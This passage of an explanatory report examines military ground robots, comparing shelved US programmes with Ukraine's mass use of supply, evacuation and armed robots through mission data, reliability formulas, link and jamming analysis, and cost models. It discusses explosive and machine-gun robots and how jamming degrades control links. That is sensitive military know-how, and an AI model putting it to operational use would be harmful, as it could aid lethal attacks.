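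*AUSA 2026* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that many companies displayed flat, four-wheeled robots, which visitors called "skateboards", at the Army's main trade show in October 2026. The companies were competing for Project Sustainment, an Army programme mostly about moving supplies. Wheels are usually cheaper to buy and maintain than the RCV's tracks. AM General offered a robot built on the chassis of the Humvee, which the Army had stopped buying in the same round of cuts that ended the RCV. The robot can carry four pallets, but the company has also shown it with a 30 mm cannon and missiles for shooting down drones.

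In 2010 the Army dropped the supply-carrying version of its MULE robotic vehicle and kept the armed version, but by late 2026 it was looking for supply robots first.

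## Which ground robots did armies keep, and why did Ukraine adopt so many?

While the US Army was abandoning the MULE, its soldiers were using thousands of much smaller robots against roadside bombs. The Army later bought several hundred robots to carry equipment for infantry squads, and by November 2026 Ukraine's ground robots were completing more than a thousand supply and rescue missions a day. Many of these robots were as slow, fragile and dependent on a radio as the ones armies shelved, so they help show which faults led armies to reject a robot.

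### Bomb-disposal robots

Shay names iRobot's PackBot and the unarmed Talon as two popular models in Iraq and Afghanistan. They weighed 50 to 100 pounds and moved at up to about six miles an hour. Soldiers used them as a mechanical "point man", the member of a patrol who goes first.

These robots suited their work better than the LS3 suited a patrol. A bomb usually stays where it is, so a slow robot can reach it, and an operator who loses the signal can often try again. Nobody has to march beside the robot or wait for it. Even losing one can be useful because, as Shay points out, if someone attacks a robot inside a building, the soldiers outside learn that the building is unsafe. A pack robot that breaks down only leaves the squad with 400 pounds of gear to deal with.

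Doing without a bomb-disposal robot was also much more dangerous than doing without an LS3. Somebody had to approach the bomb or enter a tunnel in person, whereas Marines without an LS3 could carry their own packs or use a wheeled vehicle. So a bomb-disposal robot that often failed could still be worth having, because each success kept a person away from a bomb.

### The US Army's load carrier

The Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET) is a closer comparison with the LS3, because it does almost the same job on wheels. Infantry units tried four competing vehicles before the Army chose General Dynamics' version. The company won a $249 million production contract in 2020 and was on track to deliver 675 vehicles by October 2024, according to *Marines test robotic mule that could carry weapons, sensors* (South, 2024).

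The S-MET can carry up to 1,000 pounds for 60 miles over three days. That is two and a half times the load the LS3 was supposed to carry, over about the same distance per day. In exchange, the Army gave up on a carrier that could follow foot soldiers almost anywhere.

If the contract covered only vehicles, each S-MET cost about $370,000, more than a SWORDS robot but about an eighth of the reported price of an RCV. So an army at peace will pay a fairly high price for a supply robot that suits the work, though 675 vehicles is few for the whole US Army.

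The Marine Corps moved more slowly. In 2016 Marines tested a tracked vehicle that could carry 600 pounds on land, but only 300 if it also had to cross water, and it ran out of power after about 15 miles. In December 2023 they spent two weeks in Hawaii testing a six-wheeled electric carrier from the South Korean company Hanwha. They drove it over soft sand and rutted roads, and had it follow a soldier and travel between set points. Hanwha says it can travel 62 miles and carry 1,200 pounds. But South reports that the Corps still had no established requirement for such vehicles, eight years after it put the LS3 into storage.

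### What Ukraine's robots carry

Most of Ukraine's ground robots also carry supplies, but over the most dangerous part of the route. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how large trucks bring goods to distribution points in the rear, and soldiers then move them by pickup, then by all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and finally on foot. Each transfer reduces the load and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice. Robots take over the final miles and can bring out the wounded on the way back.

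The best documented user is the 3rd Assault Brigade. About 95 per cent of its robots' tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. Its robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a month a year later. The brigade says a person carries 20 kilograms on average, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025). At that load, soldiers would need 15,000 trips a month on foot to move 300 tonnes, or 500 a day. A robot like the Tarhan, which Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes as a box on a chassis carrying almost 200 kilograms, could move the same weight in about 1,500 trips.

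Other units report high percentages, but these are hard to compare. Bidochko reports that robots handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. In an air assault brigade, robots carry 10 to 12 tonnes a month, which Odessa Journal puts at roughly 80 per cent of the brigade's frontline supplies. The whole brigade would then need about 14 tonnes a month, a twentieth of what the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots carry. Differences in brigade size and length of front probably don't explain so large a gap, so the units may be counting different parts of the journey.

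### What the mission counts include

Ukrinform's *Ground robots have already carried out more than 200,000 missions this year* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's count of supply and evacuation missions for every month up to November. The daily averages in the table are calculated from these counts.

| Month in 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
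| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,395 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |
| **Total** | **203,019** | **608** |

A unit plans each mission in DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' digital battle management system, and reports its outcome there. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, then verify the result. This process produces small corrections. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* gives the ministry's original August figure as 25,143, which the ministry later lowered by seven.

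Units earn points for verified missions and can spend them on more than 800 products in an online market. They order directly from the manufacturer and the state pays, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Bringing back one wounded soldier earns 70 to 120 points, depending on the difficulty (dev.ua's *DELTA added planning for ground robot missions*), while destroying a tank earned 40 on a scale that Janes reported. Units therefore have a strong reason to use robots for rescues and to record every mission.

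They may also have a reason to split one load into two trips. Verification can catch an invented mission, but it wouldn't catch a split load, because both trips are real. The published totals don't include the weight carried or the distance travelled. They also cover only completed missions, so they can't be used to work out how often robots fail.

Some of the growth probably comes from better recording. Odessa Journal's *Ground robotic systems conduct 24,500 missions on frontline* (2026) reports just over 2,900 missions in November 2025, about an eleventh of the figure a year later. The number of units using robots rose from 67 that November to 167 in March, while missions per unit rose only from about 43 to 54, so most of the growth over those months came from additional units. Some of these units may already have been using robots and started logging their missions only once they could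 earn points. The real increase over the year is therefore probably less than elevenfold, though the 3rd Assault Brigade's deliveries show that use was growing quickly before then.

Growth in the daily average slowed from 26 per cent in August to less than 5 per cent in November. The ministry's figures don't show whether Ukraine was running short of robots, operators or suitable routes.

### Six robots for one soldier

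Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades sent six ground robots to fetch him, and all six were destroyed. The seventh brought him back alive in a 64-kilometre mission.

Bidochko argues that losing six robots in seven attempts was justifiable because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly across ground under drone surveillance. The same loss rate would be disastrous for almost any other vehicle. The story comes from ArmyInform, the Defence Ministry's news agency, which has much more reason to report a successful rescue than a failed one. It therefore shows how many robots commanders were willing to lose to rescue one person, but not how often such attempts succeed.

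In March 2026, commanders judged a route near Pokrovsk too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so a Bizon robot went to collect a wounded soldier. The trip was about 12 kilometres each way and took 12 hours. A drone hit the robot, and it briefly lost contact with its operator, but the soldier survived.

A robot can drive right up to a casualty, while a pickup might have to stop dozens of metres away, leaving soldiers to carry the casualty across open ground. But evacuation by robot is slow, and Kyiv Post reports that it typically takes around three hours. A flying drone checks the route before the robot sets out, and armed drones often protect it on the way.

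### Why Ukraine adopted so many

Ukraine needed ground robots because drones had made the areas behind its positions too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Robot operators told Odessa Journal that Russian drones constantly watch the roads there, lay mines on them and wait in ambush. These "kill zones" usually reach about 5 kilometres back, and more than 20 in the worst places. Bidochko cites cases of soldiers having to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave a position.

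Russian units also turned to small, simple robots when Ukrainian drones threatened their supply routes. The Russian army had first chosen the Uran-9, and its officials, factories and ideas about robots differ from Ukraine's. Both armies made the same choice under the same threat despite these differences, which is good evidence that the threat mattered.

Small attack drones don't fully explain why Ukraine adopted ground robots when it did. The drones had already become central to the war in 2023 and 2024, but at the start of 2025 even the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots were moving just 30 tonnes a month. Heavy flying drones are an alternative to ground robots, and Bidochko notes that they now deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. Ground robots are better at carrying heavy loads and wounded soldiers.

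Ukraine's shortage of soldiers increased its need for robots. Its Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Russia also uses ground robots despite having more soldiers, so an army doesn't need to be short of people to value robots on these routes.

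**Better control links** made long journeys possible. The Uran-9's operators in Syria lost the signal beyond a few hundred metres. Ukraine had similar trouble at first, when Shephard's *Ukraine's ground robot army still finding its feet* reported that the available communications were unfit for ground robots. Now an operator can steer a Tarhan through its camera from dozens of kilometres away. Many robots use Starlink, a network of satellites in low orbit, so houses and hills between the robot and its operator no longer block the signal. A relay radio on a mast or a flying drone has a similar effect because it raises the antenna above them.

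Low orbit also reduces the delay. Shay's quarter of a second in each direction was for satellites 22,300 miles up. Starlink's are only about 340 miles up, so the signal spends less than a hundredth of a second going up and down, though the network adds some delay. Even if the total were a tenth of a second, a robot at a slow walking pace would move only about four inches in that time. The RCV needed a faster response because it had to drive at 20 miles an hour and aim a gun.

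Without such links, a 64-kilometre rescue by remote control would be almost impossible. But Ukraine has used Starlink since 2022, well before ground robots became common, so the links alone did not cause the growth either.

**Low prices** allowed Ukraine to keep replacing the robots it lost. In April 2026 the defence minister said Ukraine would order 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025. UNITED24 Media reports that the procurement agency had by then signed 19 contracts worth about $250 million. That would be about $10,000 per robot if the contracts covered the whole order, but they may have covered only part of it, so the real price was probably higher. Even at $50,000 each, Ukraine could buy 60 robots for the reported price of one RCV, and the six robots lost in the rescue would have cost $300,000.

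Ukraine needs that many because the robots do not last long. On active parts of the front they usually survive only three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *More than 90% of a combat route on AI* (2026). If that were true everywhere, the 203,019 missions recorded by November would have used up about 58,000 robots. Ukraine planned to build at least 50,000 in all of 2026, so the average robot probably lasts somewhat longer. The 5th Assault Brigade lost some of its robots on their first trip, while others have completed dozens, according to razomua.media.

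Low prices are partly a result of adoption. The Jamestown Foundation (2026) expected larger production runs to lower the cost of each robot. In January it reported a plan for more than 20,000 robots that year, less than half the later target. The first units to use robots could not have benefited from savings from later orders, but they did benefit from a simple design. A box on wheels needs no heavy armour, stabilised cannon or missile circuits, which had caused much of the Uran-9's trouble.

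Organisation best explains why some Ukrainian units use robots much more than others, since all of them face drones and can buy from the same market. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 300 tonnes by robot in January 2026. If that took about 1,500 trips, the brigade accounted for a fifth of all the robot missions Ukraine recorded that month.

The brigade had started early, in May 2024, when a battalion commander told Mykola Zinkevych, an assault group commander known as "Makar", to develop ground robots. Zinkevych told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that his team first worked on supply and evacuation and shared what it learned with the rest of the brigade. The team began purely offensive missions only in summer 2025. The brigade now has one unit, NOVA, for supply and evacuation and another, NC13, for attacks. One of its officers, Viktor Pavlov, founded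 a school for robot operators.

Soldiers can repair and change the robots quickly in workshops near the front. In NC13's workshop, Reuters saw one robot with a fire hose and another with a rack for rocket launchers. The US Army sent SWORDS to Iraq without agreed tactics, whereas the Ukrainian brigade learned by running real supply missions for a year.

Organisation is probably only part of the reason for the difference. The Third Army Corps is one of Ukraine's best regarded formations, and its commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, is enthusiastic about robots. The brigade may get more money and better recruits than others, which would help it both to acquire robots and to form units around them. Before it announced NC13 in September 2025, its robots were already carrying 30 tonnes a month, so the specialised unit followed from successful use.

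The need came first, and the other changes would have had little effect without it. The S-MET supply robot works, but the army bought only hundreds because soldiers can usually deliver supplies some other way. Ukraine had to find another way to deliver them. Once communication links were good enough and robots were cheap enough to lose, units that could train operators and make repairs had little reason to wait for a better model. A later section compares this explanation with theories of how armies adopt new weapons.

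Ukraine also tested ground robots while already using them in combat, which would be difficult under the Pentagon's ordinary process. Defence Blog's *Ukraine runs largest ground drone trial yet* describes a trial by Brave1 in which most of the vehicles completed the route with heavy loads. Brave1 noted that combat units were already using such systems, so the trial was helping the army choose which robots to use after it had accepted that it needed them.

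### The faults that remain

Bidochko lists mines, attack drones, gunfire, broken communications and difficult terrain as frequent causes of loss. Reuters adds that the robots struggle with physical obstacles. Sand and mud can also trap them. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* includes a photograph of soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside a road in the Donetsk region in November 2026. Near the front, there may be nobody who can safely push a stuck robot free.

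Operators are also still learning to use the machines. In the 33rd Mechanized Brigade, they train during combat missions. One of them, known as "Sid", said in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* that he did not yet know what he could and could not do, but that the work already had to be done.

Many of the same faults counted against the shelved robots. Nobody has published failure rates that would allow a comparison, and the Ukrainian robots may have some of these faults less often. But an army can keep a robot that gets stuck, loses its signal and is often destroyed. Whether it does depends on what the army loses when the robot fails.

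### How much the robots drive themselves

Human operators remotely drive almost all of the robots in Ukraine's fleet. Autonomous driving is only beginning to appear in combat. The most detailed account is of a supply mission that the Lava regiment announced in October 2026. Its robot drove itself along 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv region, and an operator took over for the other 1.4 kilometres.

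h.ua's *Ground robot with AI covers 93% of a route in the Kharkiv sector* (2026) explains how the system works. A special robot first drives the route and scans it with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, to build a three-dimensional model. The delivery robot then follows that model. Its cameras recognise the road, the verge and obstacles as it goes, and its software decides how to move. The operator can correct the route or set the speed on a particular stretch without steering continuously.

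This could reduce the robot's dependence on Starlink and let the operator watch for drones, mines and ambushes. The regiment eventually wants one operator to manage several robots at once, which will be difficult as long as someone has to be ready to take over. In the October mission the operator took over ahead of dense vegetation, and two of four robots could need help at once. Someone also has to get the scanning robot along the route first, and a new crater or burnt-out truck can make part of its model of the route wrong.

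The 93 per cent came from a successful mission. InternetUA reports that AI can manage on average only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes, because of difficult ground and barriers.

The robot maker Tencore similarly claims that AI drove its robots along a front-line route for 17 hours. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that the company had earlier described its first combat mission, in the summer, as only "maybe" the first in the world. Before these missions took place, Ukraine had already completed well over 50,000 without self-driving in 2026 alone, so the lack of autonomy did not prevent mass adoption.

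RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains why autonomy matters more for a robot that fights. Navigating a battlefield takes a great deal of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes it more expensive and complicated, but keeping it elsewhere makes the robot depend on a communications link. RAND considers this a serious obstacle for robots that would do the work of infantry, but less of a problem for supply and evacuation.

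### What armed robots have done

Armed robots do a small share of the work, but they have gone far beyond what SWORDS did in Iraq. Some, like NC13's four-wheeled Hyena, carry explosives up to an enemy dugout and blow themselves up. Washington Monthly (2026) describes operators planning a night mission in which three such robots would drive for five or six hours to reach a Russian bunker. The Lowy Institute reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade sent a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines against troops sheltering in a building.

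Others carry guns and are meant to return, such as the Droid TW-12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun. The National (2026) reports that it is remotely operated and not fully autonomous. Its maker, DevDroid, which has reason to publicise its toughest example, told UNITED24 Media that one robot kept working through five drone strikes before a sixth disabled it, although one of the first two hits had damaged its aiming module.

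Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots several times. UNITED24 Media describes a surrender in the Kharkiv region in July 2025 as the first to ground robots, but the Lowy Institute says the first was probably near Lyman in January 2026.

Ukrainian units have also attacked without any infantry. The Khartiia brigade carried out what Bidochko calls Ukraine's first fully robotised ground operation in late 2024. In May 2026 the Lava regiment attacked a Russian squad in a house in Kupiansk with flying drones, robots carrying grenade launchers and explosive robots (LB.ua's *Strike ground robots at the front* (2026)). Two months later an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. In the largest reported attack, in November, Russian sources counted 28 armed robots in one assault near Lyman (Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report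 Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Russian sources have little reason to overstate Ukraine's use of robots, though a high count could help excuse a lost position.

NC13 reports more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months. Zinkevych explained that the unit's figure of 6,000 lives saved by robots is the number of people the robots replaced. For example, destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sent two explosive robots instead. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so the number of lives saved must be much lower.

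It is also hard to separate the robots' effect from that of the rest of an operation. In autumn 2026 the Third Army Corps recaptured 176 square kilometres in Operation Vivaldi, in which bomber drones dropped explosive ground robots behind Russian lines. But Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots*, credits the reconnaissance that had located Russian command posts more than the robots. Robots still can't clear a trench or a building the way an infantry team can. Lev Pashko, chief of staff of the Azov brigade, calls them "workhorses" and does not see them as replacements for soldiers (razomua.media's *A robot doesn't bleed*).

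The best known success of an armed robot involved very little movement. In 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade held a position for 45 days with one robot and its machine gun, which soldiers regularly reloaded and serviced. SWORDS did a similar job behind sandbags in Iraq, where Quinn could reasonably ask why the Army did not just use a tripod. But a gun on a tripod in Ukraine would have needed a soldier behind it, exposed to drones for 45 days.

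## How reliable must a robot be before soldiers keep it?

How reliable a robot must be depends on how long it has to work and what happens when it stops. In US Army tests, two SWORDS robots each ran for more than 500 hours, when the Army required 300. The Army still kept the robots behind sandbags in Iraq. Ukrainian units, however, have adopted thousands of robots that often last only three or four missions. No fixed standard of reliability can explain both decisions.

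### From hours to missions

Engineers usually measure reliability by the mean time between failures (MTBF), the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If a failure is equally likely in every hour, the chance that a robot works for *t* hours without one is

R(*t*) = exp(−*t*/MTBF),

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 24 hours would finish a 12-hour patrol only 61 per cent of the time. If the patrol needed four such robots and they failed independently, all four would finish only 14 per cent of the time. One robot would need an MTBF of about 234 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing.

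Repairs matter too. Availability, the share of time in which a robot is fit for use, is

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time).

The repair time includes any wait for parts. A robot that runs around the clock with an MTBF of 24 hours is available 86 per cent of the time if each repair takes four hours, but less than 5 per cent of the time if each takes three weeks. According to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan routinely shipped broken robots back to Massachusetts, while Ukrainian workshops near the front repair theirs in hours.

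The formula for R(*t*) assumes a constant failure rate, which means that a robot that has run for 20 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, and servicing it before it breaks achieves nothing. But new machines often fail early because of faulty parts, and old ones wear out. Every 48 hours, soldiers serviced and reloaded the Ukrainian robot that held a position for 45 days, according to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Performance can decline even within a day. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports that a game-playing robot made noticeably more hardware errors after about five and a half hours of continuous running.

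The failure rate also changes with the ground and the weather, so *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* builds operating conditions into the mean time to failure. Heavy rain or a jammer can stop several robots at once. For a given failure rate, shared causes like these make it more likely that all four robots on the patrol finish, and also more likely that all four fail.

### Failure rates in the field

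The best historical figures come from *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003), which followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than 50 per cent of the time. Among field robots, the vehicle itself caused 42 per cent of failures and the control system 29 per cent.

*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) used three years of data on 15 robots and found a mean time between failures of 24 hours and an availability of 54 per cent. By the formula above, that implies about 20 hours out of service per failure. But the times varied so widely that the paper warned against using the averages to predict future failures.

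*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies, including eight sets of Army field tests and the search of the World Trade Center ruins. The robots' mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on objects, accounted for half of the failures in one study, while the control system accounted for 54 per cent in another. Common causes of failure included short radio range and too little bandwidth for video. Carlson's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), reported that in two of the studies operators could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. In another study, 94 per cent of failures interrupted the robot's task until someone repaired the robot.

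A robot's reliability can improve quickly. The Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle (SUGV), a scouting robot made by iRobot, survived the end of Future Combat Systems. In 2009 it fell "well short" of its reliability requirement, according to *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. The contractor then improved the software and a circuit board and stiffened the robot's flippers. A year later, when an infantry battalion used it, the robot averaged 178 hours between failures that stopped it, against a requirement of 42, according to DOT&E's *E-IBCT SUGV*. At that rate it would finish about 93 per cent of 12-hour missions.

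In an easier engineering test that summer, the SUGV had reached 339 hours between failures. Such figures can be uncertain because tests are often short. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, found that some operational tests were shorter than the time between failures they were supposed to demonstrate (IDA, 2016).

Reliability alone did not make equipment worth having. DOT&E's *E-IBCT* shows that two kinds of ground sensor in the same trial also met their reliability requirements but gave soldiers little useful intelligence. The SUGV was the only system DOT&E thought worth fielding, even though its radio range still fell short of the required 1,000 metres.

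No army seems to have published comparable figures for the ground robots it uses now. A Ukrainian commander told Euromaidan Press that his country's forces use about 150 models and that many do not suit the front, where soil can clog their running gear. Civilian robots still break down too. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that technical problems kept a legged Spot inactive for 31.8 per cent of the final field test, in which a team of robots rehearsed exploring the Moon.

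A robot can also fail often and still finish most of its missions. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, used language models, with human checks, to sort reports of 445 missions by an autonomous underwater robot. Something departed from the plan in 43 per cent of the missions, but only 24 ended early. Over roughly 5,400 hours, that is at least one problem every 28 hours but only one aborted mission every 225. The robot's software or its operators often dealt with the problem during the mission. The sea is very different from a battlefield, but an army could likewise help its robots recover from faults it cannot prevent.

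### How a control link fails

Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article, drove a Talon robot daily as a bomb-disposal technician in Afghanistan in 2013. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost its signal around buildings and ditches. When that happened, the team leader had to approach the bomb and disarm it by hand.

In open space, the power that reaches a radio receiver falls with the square of its distance from the transmitter, so a wall that lets through a hundredth of the power cuts the range to a tenth. A three-kilometre link would shrink to 300 metres, about the Uran-9's shortest range among low buildings in Syria. The loss is harder to predict near the ground, where reflected waves can partly cancel the direct one and a ditch or hill can block it.

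A working link may still be too slow for usable video, which needs far more data than steering commands. Rivero reports that Starlink terminals in Ukraine sometimes provide as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor.

A jammer adds noise on the frequencies the robot uses, until the robot's receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. If the jammer is as powerful as the operator's transmitter but half as far from the robot, its noise arrives four times as strong as the signal. An attacking robot usually drives away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, so its radio link tends to be worst where it has to fight.

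Satellite links avoid many obstacles, but they can be jammed. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated systems to flood the frequencies that Starlink terminals rely on. Ukrainian units switch between satellites, radio, aerial relays and fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot affect the cable, but the cable can snag or break. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* reports that in May 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, named connectivity rather than hardware as the main constraint on ground robots.

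When a robot loses its link to the operator, it can stop and wait, drive back along its route, or carry on alone. Stopping is the simplest because it needs no navigation, and the U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) makes a safe stop the minimum requirement.

The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) describes how to test what a robot does when it loses its control signal. Testers connect the robot to its control unit by cable and weaken the signal in steps until the link fails. They wait at least three minutes in case the robot does something unexpected, then restore the signal. Stopping when the signal is lost is sensible on a test range, but on a road in Ukraine it can leave the robot stranded in view of enemy drones.

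Even when the link holds, delay lowers the speed at which a robot can safely drive. The 18 inches of blind travel in Shay's satellite example don't include the operator's reaction time or the braking distance. Suppose the operator can recognise a ditch five metres ahead and takes one second to react, and the robot slows by 3 metres per second every second. With no delay, it could safely drive at up to about 12 kilometres an hour. With a half-second delay, the limit would fall to about 9, and a 20-kilometre route would take nearly half an hour longer.

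### What autonomy repairs, and what it adds

A robot that steers itself does not need a continuous link to a distant operator, so the delay in that link no longer limits its speed. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drove itself over rough ground at 22 to 36 kilometres an hour with all its computing on board. Its developers still had to compensate for delays within the system and keep the computer from overheating.

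Autonomy cannot make up for an unreliable vehicle, because the failure rates of a robot's parts add up. Suppose the link to the operator fails every 10 hours on average and the vehicle every 40. The robot then fails every 8 hours on average. Replacing the link with software that fails every 20 hours raises this to about 13 hours, and even perfect software could not raise it above 40.

*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) describes a long off-road run in which people had to intervene eight times. In five cases the robot's tyres could not grip wet ground, which better software would not have fixed. In two others, small trees stood in its sensors' blind spots, and in the last, its planning software smoothed out tight turns it needed to make between trees.

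A good laboratory score does not guarantee good driving. *FLINT* (2026) compares several versions of a system that judges which ground a robot can cross. The version trained on images labelled by people did best on a standard set of test images, but two versions trained without those labels beat it outdoors. The best performer outdoors drove itself 99 per cent of the time. However, no version went further than about 810 metres without help. With one intervention every 810 metres, a 20-kilometre supply route would need about 25 interventions.

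*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) found that when people had to take over, they usually drove the robots for less than 20 seconds or five metres, but they tended to intervene repeatedly in certain parts of a mission. That could be a problem for a military robot, because dense trees and ruins can confuse its software and also block the radio link an operator needs to help.

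### How often can a robot afford to fail?

The answer depends on what soldiers gain from a success and lose from a failure. Let *B* be the benefit of a successful mission, *L* the harm from a failed one and *C* the cost of trying, all in the same units. The robot is worth using if *R* × *B* is greater than *C* + (1 − *R*) × *L*, which means that its chance of success, *R*, must be greater than

(*C* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*).

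Suppose a bomb-disposal robot has a benefit of 10 when it succeeds, because it keeps a person away from the bomb, a harm of 1 when it fails, and a cost of 1 either way. It is worth using if it succeeds more than 18 per cent of the time. A pack robot on patrol might have a benefit of only 3, because the squad could manage without it, and a harm of 5, because a breakdown strands the squad with its load. At the same cost, it has to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why soldiers could reasonably keep the less reliable of two robots.

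An officer in Ukraine cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Few armies would accept that failure rate for a lorry with a driver, but RAND points out that the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot.

### The cost of a completed delivery

For supply robots, much of this comparison comes down to money. Let *P* be the robot's price, *q* the chance of losing it on a trip, *s* the chance that the load arrives and *c* the cost of running the trip. Over *N* trips, the army loses *qN* robots, pays *cN* in running costs and completes *sN* deliveries. The expected cost per completed delivery is therefore

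(*qP* + *c*) / *s*.

The U.S. Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* gives prices for two robots. The Ukrainian Vepr costs roughly $8,000 to $20,000 and carries up to 600 pounds. The American S-MET is supposed to carry 2,000 pounds, and early models cost about $100,000. The table uses the Vepr's top price. The running cost of $300 per trip and the chances of loss and delivery are assumptions. On the dangerous route, a robot lasts four trips on average.

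| Route | Robot | Chance of loss | Chance of delivery | Cost per delivery | Cost per 100 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | $20,000, 600 pounds | 25% | 80% | $6,625 | $1,104 |
| Dangerous | $100,000, 2,000 pounds | 25% | 80% | $31,625 | $1,581 |
| Quiet | $20,000, 600 pounds | 0.5% | 95% | $421 | $70 |
| Quiet | $100,000, 2,000 pounds | 0.5% | 95% | $842 | $42 |

The cheap robot is the better buy on the dangerous route, where lost vehicles account for most of the cost. The larger robot is the better buy on the quiet route if it travels full, because it spreads the running cost over more cargo. If a front-line position needs only 600 pounds, the larger robot costs almost five times as much per delivery as the cheap one on the dangerous route. A $3 million RCV would cost nearly $940,000 per completed trip on that route.

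The comparison is too favorable to the S-MET. The production version carries 1,000 pounds and may have cost about $370,000, which would make it the more expensive choice on both routes.

Better reliability is also worth less when the enemy soon destroys the robot anyway. Suppose a trip on the dangerous route takes three hours and any breakdown loses both robot and load. A robot with an MTBF of 24 hours avoids a breakdown on 88 per cent of trips, and one with an MTBF of 234 hours does so on 99 per cent. When robots lost to the enemy are also counted, the army could justify paying only about 45 per cent more for the second robot, although it is nearly ten times as reliable.

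A brigade that fights this way needs a steady supply of replacements. Bidochko cites the head of the robot maker Tencore as saying that one Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025. At $20,000 each, those losses would cost $40,000 to $100,000 a day. The formula leaves out the value of the soldiers who would otherwise have made the trips, and including it would justify even higher losses.

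### Why a gun changes the calculation

Mean time between failures (MTBF) counts a flat battery and an unexpected turn as one failure each. Safety engineers also consider the worst result each failure could plausibly cause. The Army's 2008 test procedure grades hazards by probability, from "frequent" to "improbable", and by severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which includes death.

According to the procedure, ground robots have a "high incidence of uncontrolled movement", with causes that include radio interference, mechanical failures and software design. Testers therefore start with the robot raised on stands where possible, so it cannot drive off. They also need an emergency stop that works independently of the robot's computers and the operator's controls.

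A small unarmed robot that suddenly turns ten degrees may bruise somebody's leg, and people can avoid that by standing back. If an armed robot makes the same turn while its operator is firing its machine gun, the aim shifts by about 18 metres at a range of 100 metres. Standing back gives little protection against bullets that travel more than a kilometre, and an emergency stop may come too late because a light machine gun can fire more than ten rounds a second.

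Safety features can also make a robot less useful. After its modifications, SWORDS ignored commands that arrived late, which protected people nearby but could leave the robot unresponsive when the link was poor. Such a pause delays a supply robot, but it may stop an armed one in the middle of a fight.

The SWORDS tests were too short to show that uncommanded movements were rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such movements happen less than once in 10,000 hours, ten robots would have to run eight hours a day for just over a year without making one.

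## Do soldiers reject robots because they do not trust them?

Distrust did keep some robots out of action, but it was rarely the distrust of the soldiers who operated them. In the best documented cases, commanders and programme officials held the robots back. Officers have to decide how far to trust a robot before they know how reliable it is, because few armies will run ten robots for a year to prove that uncommanded movements are rare.

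### Trust that fits the machine

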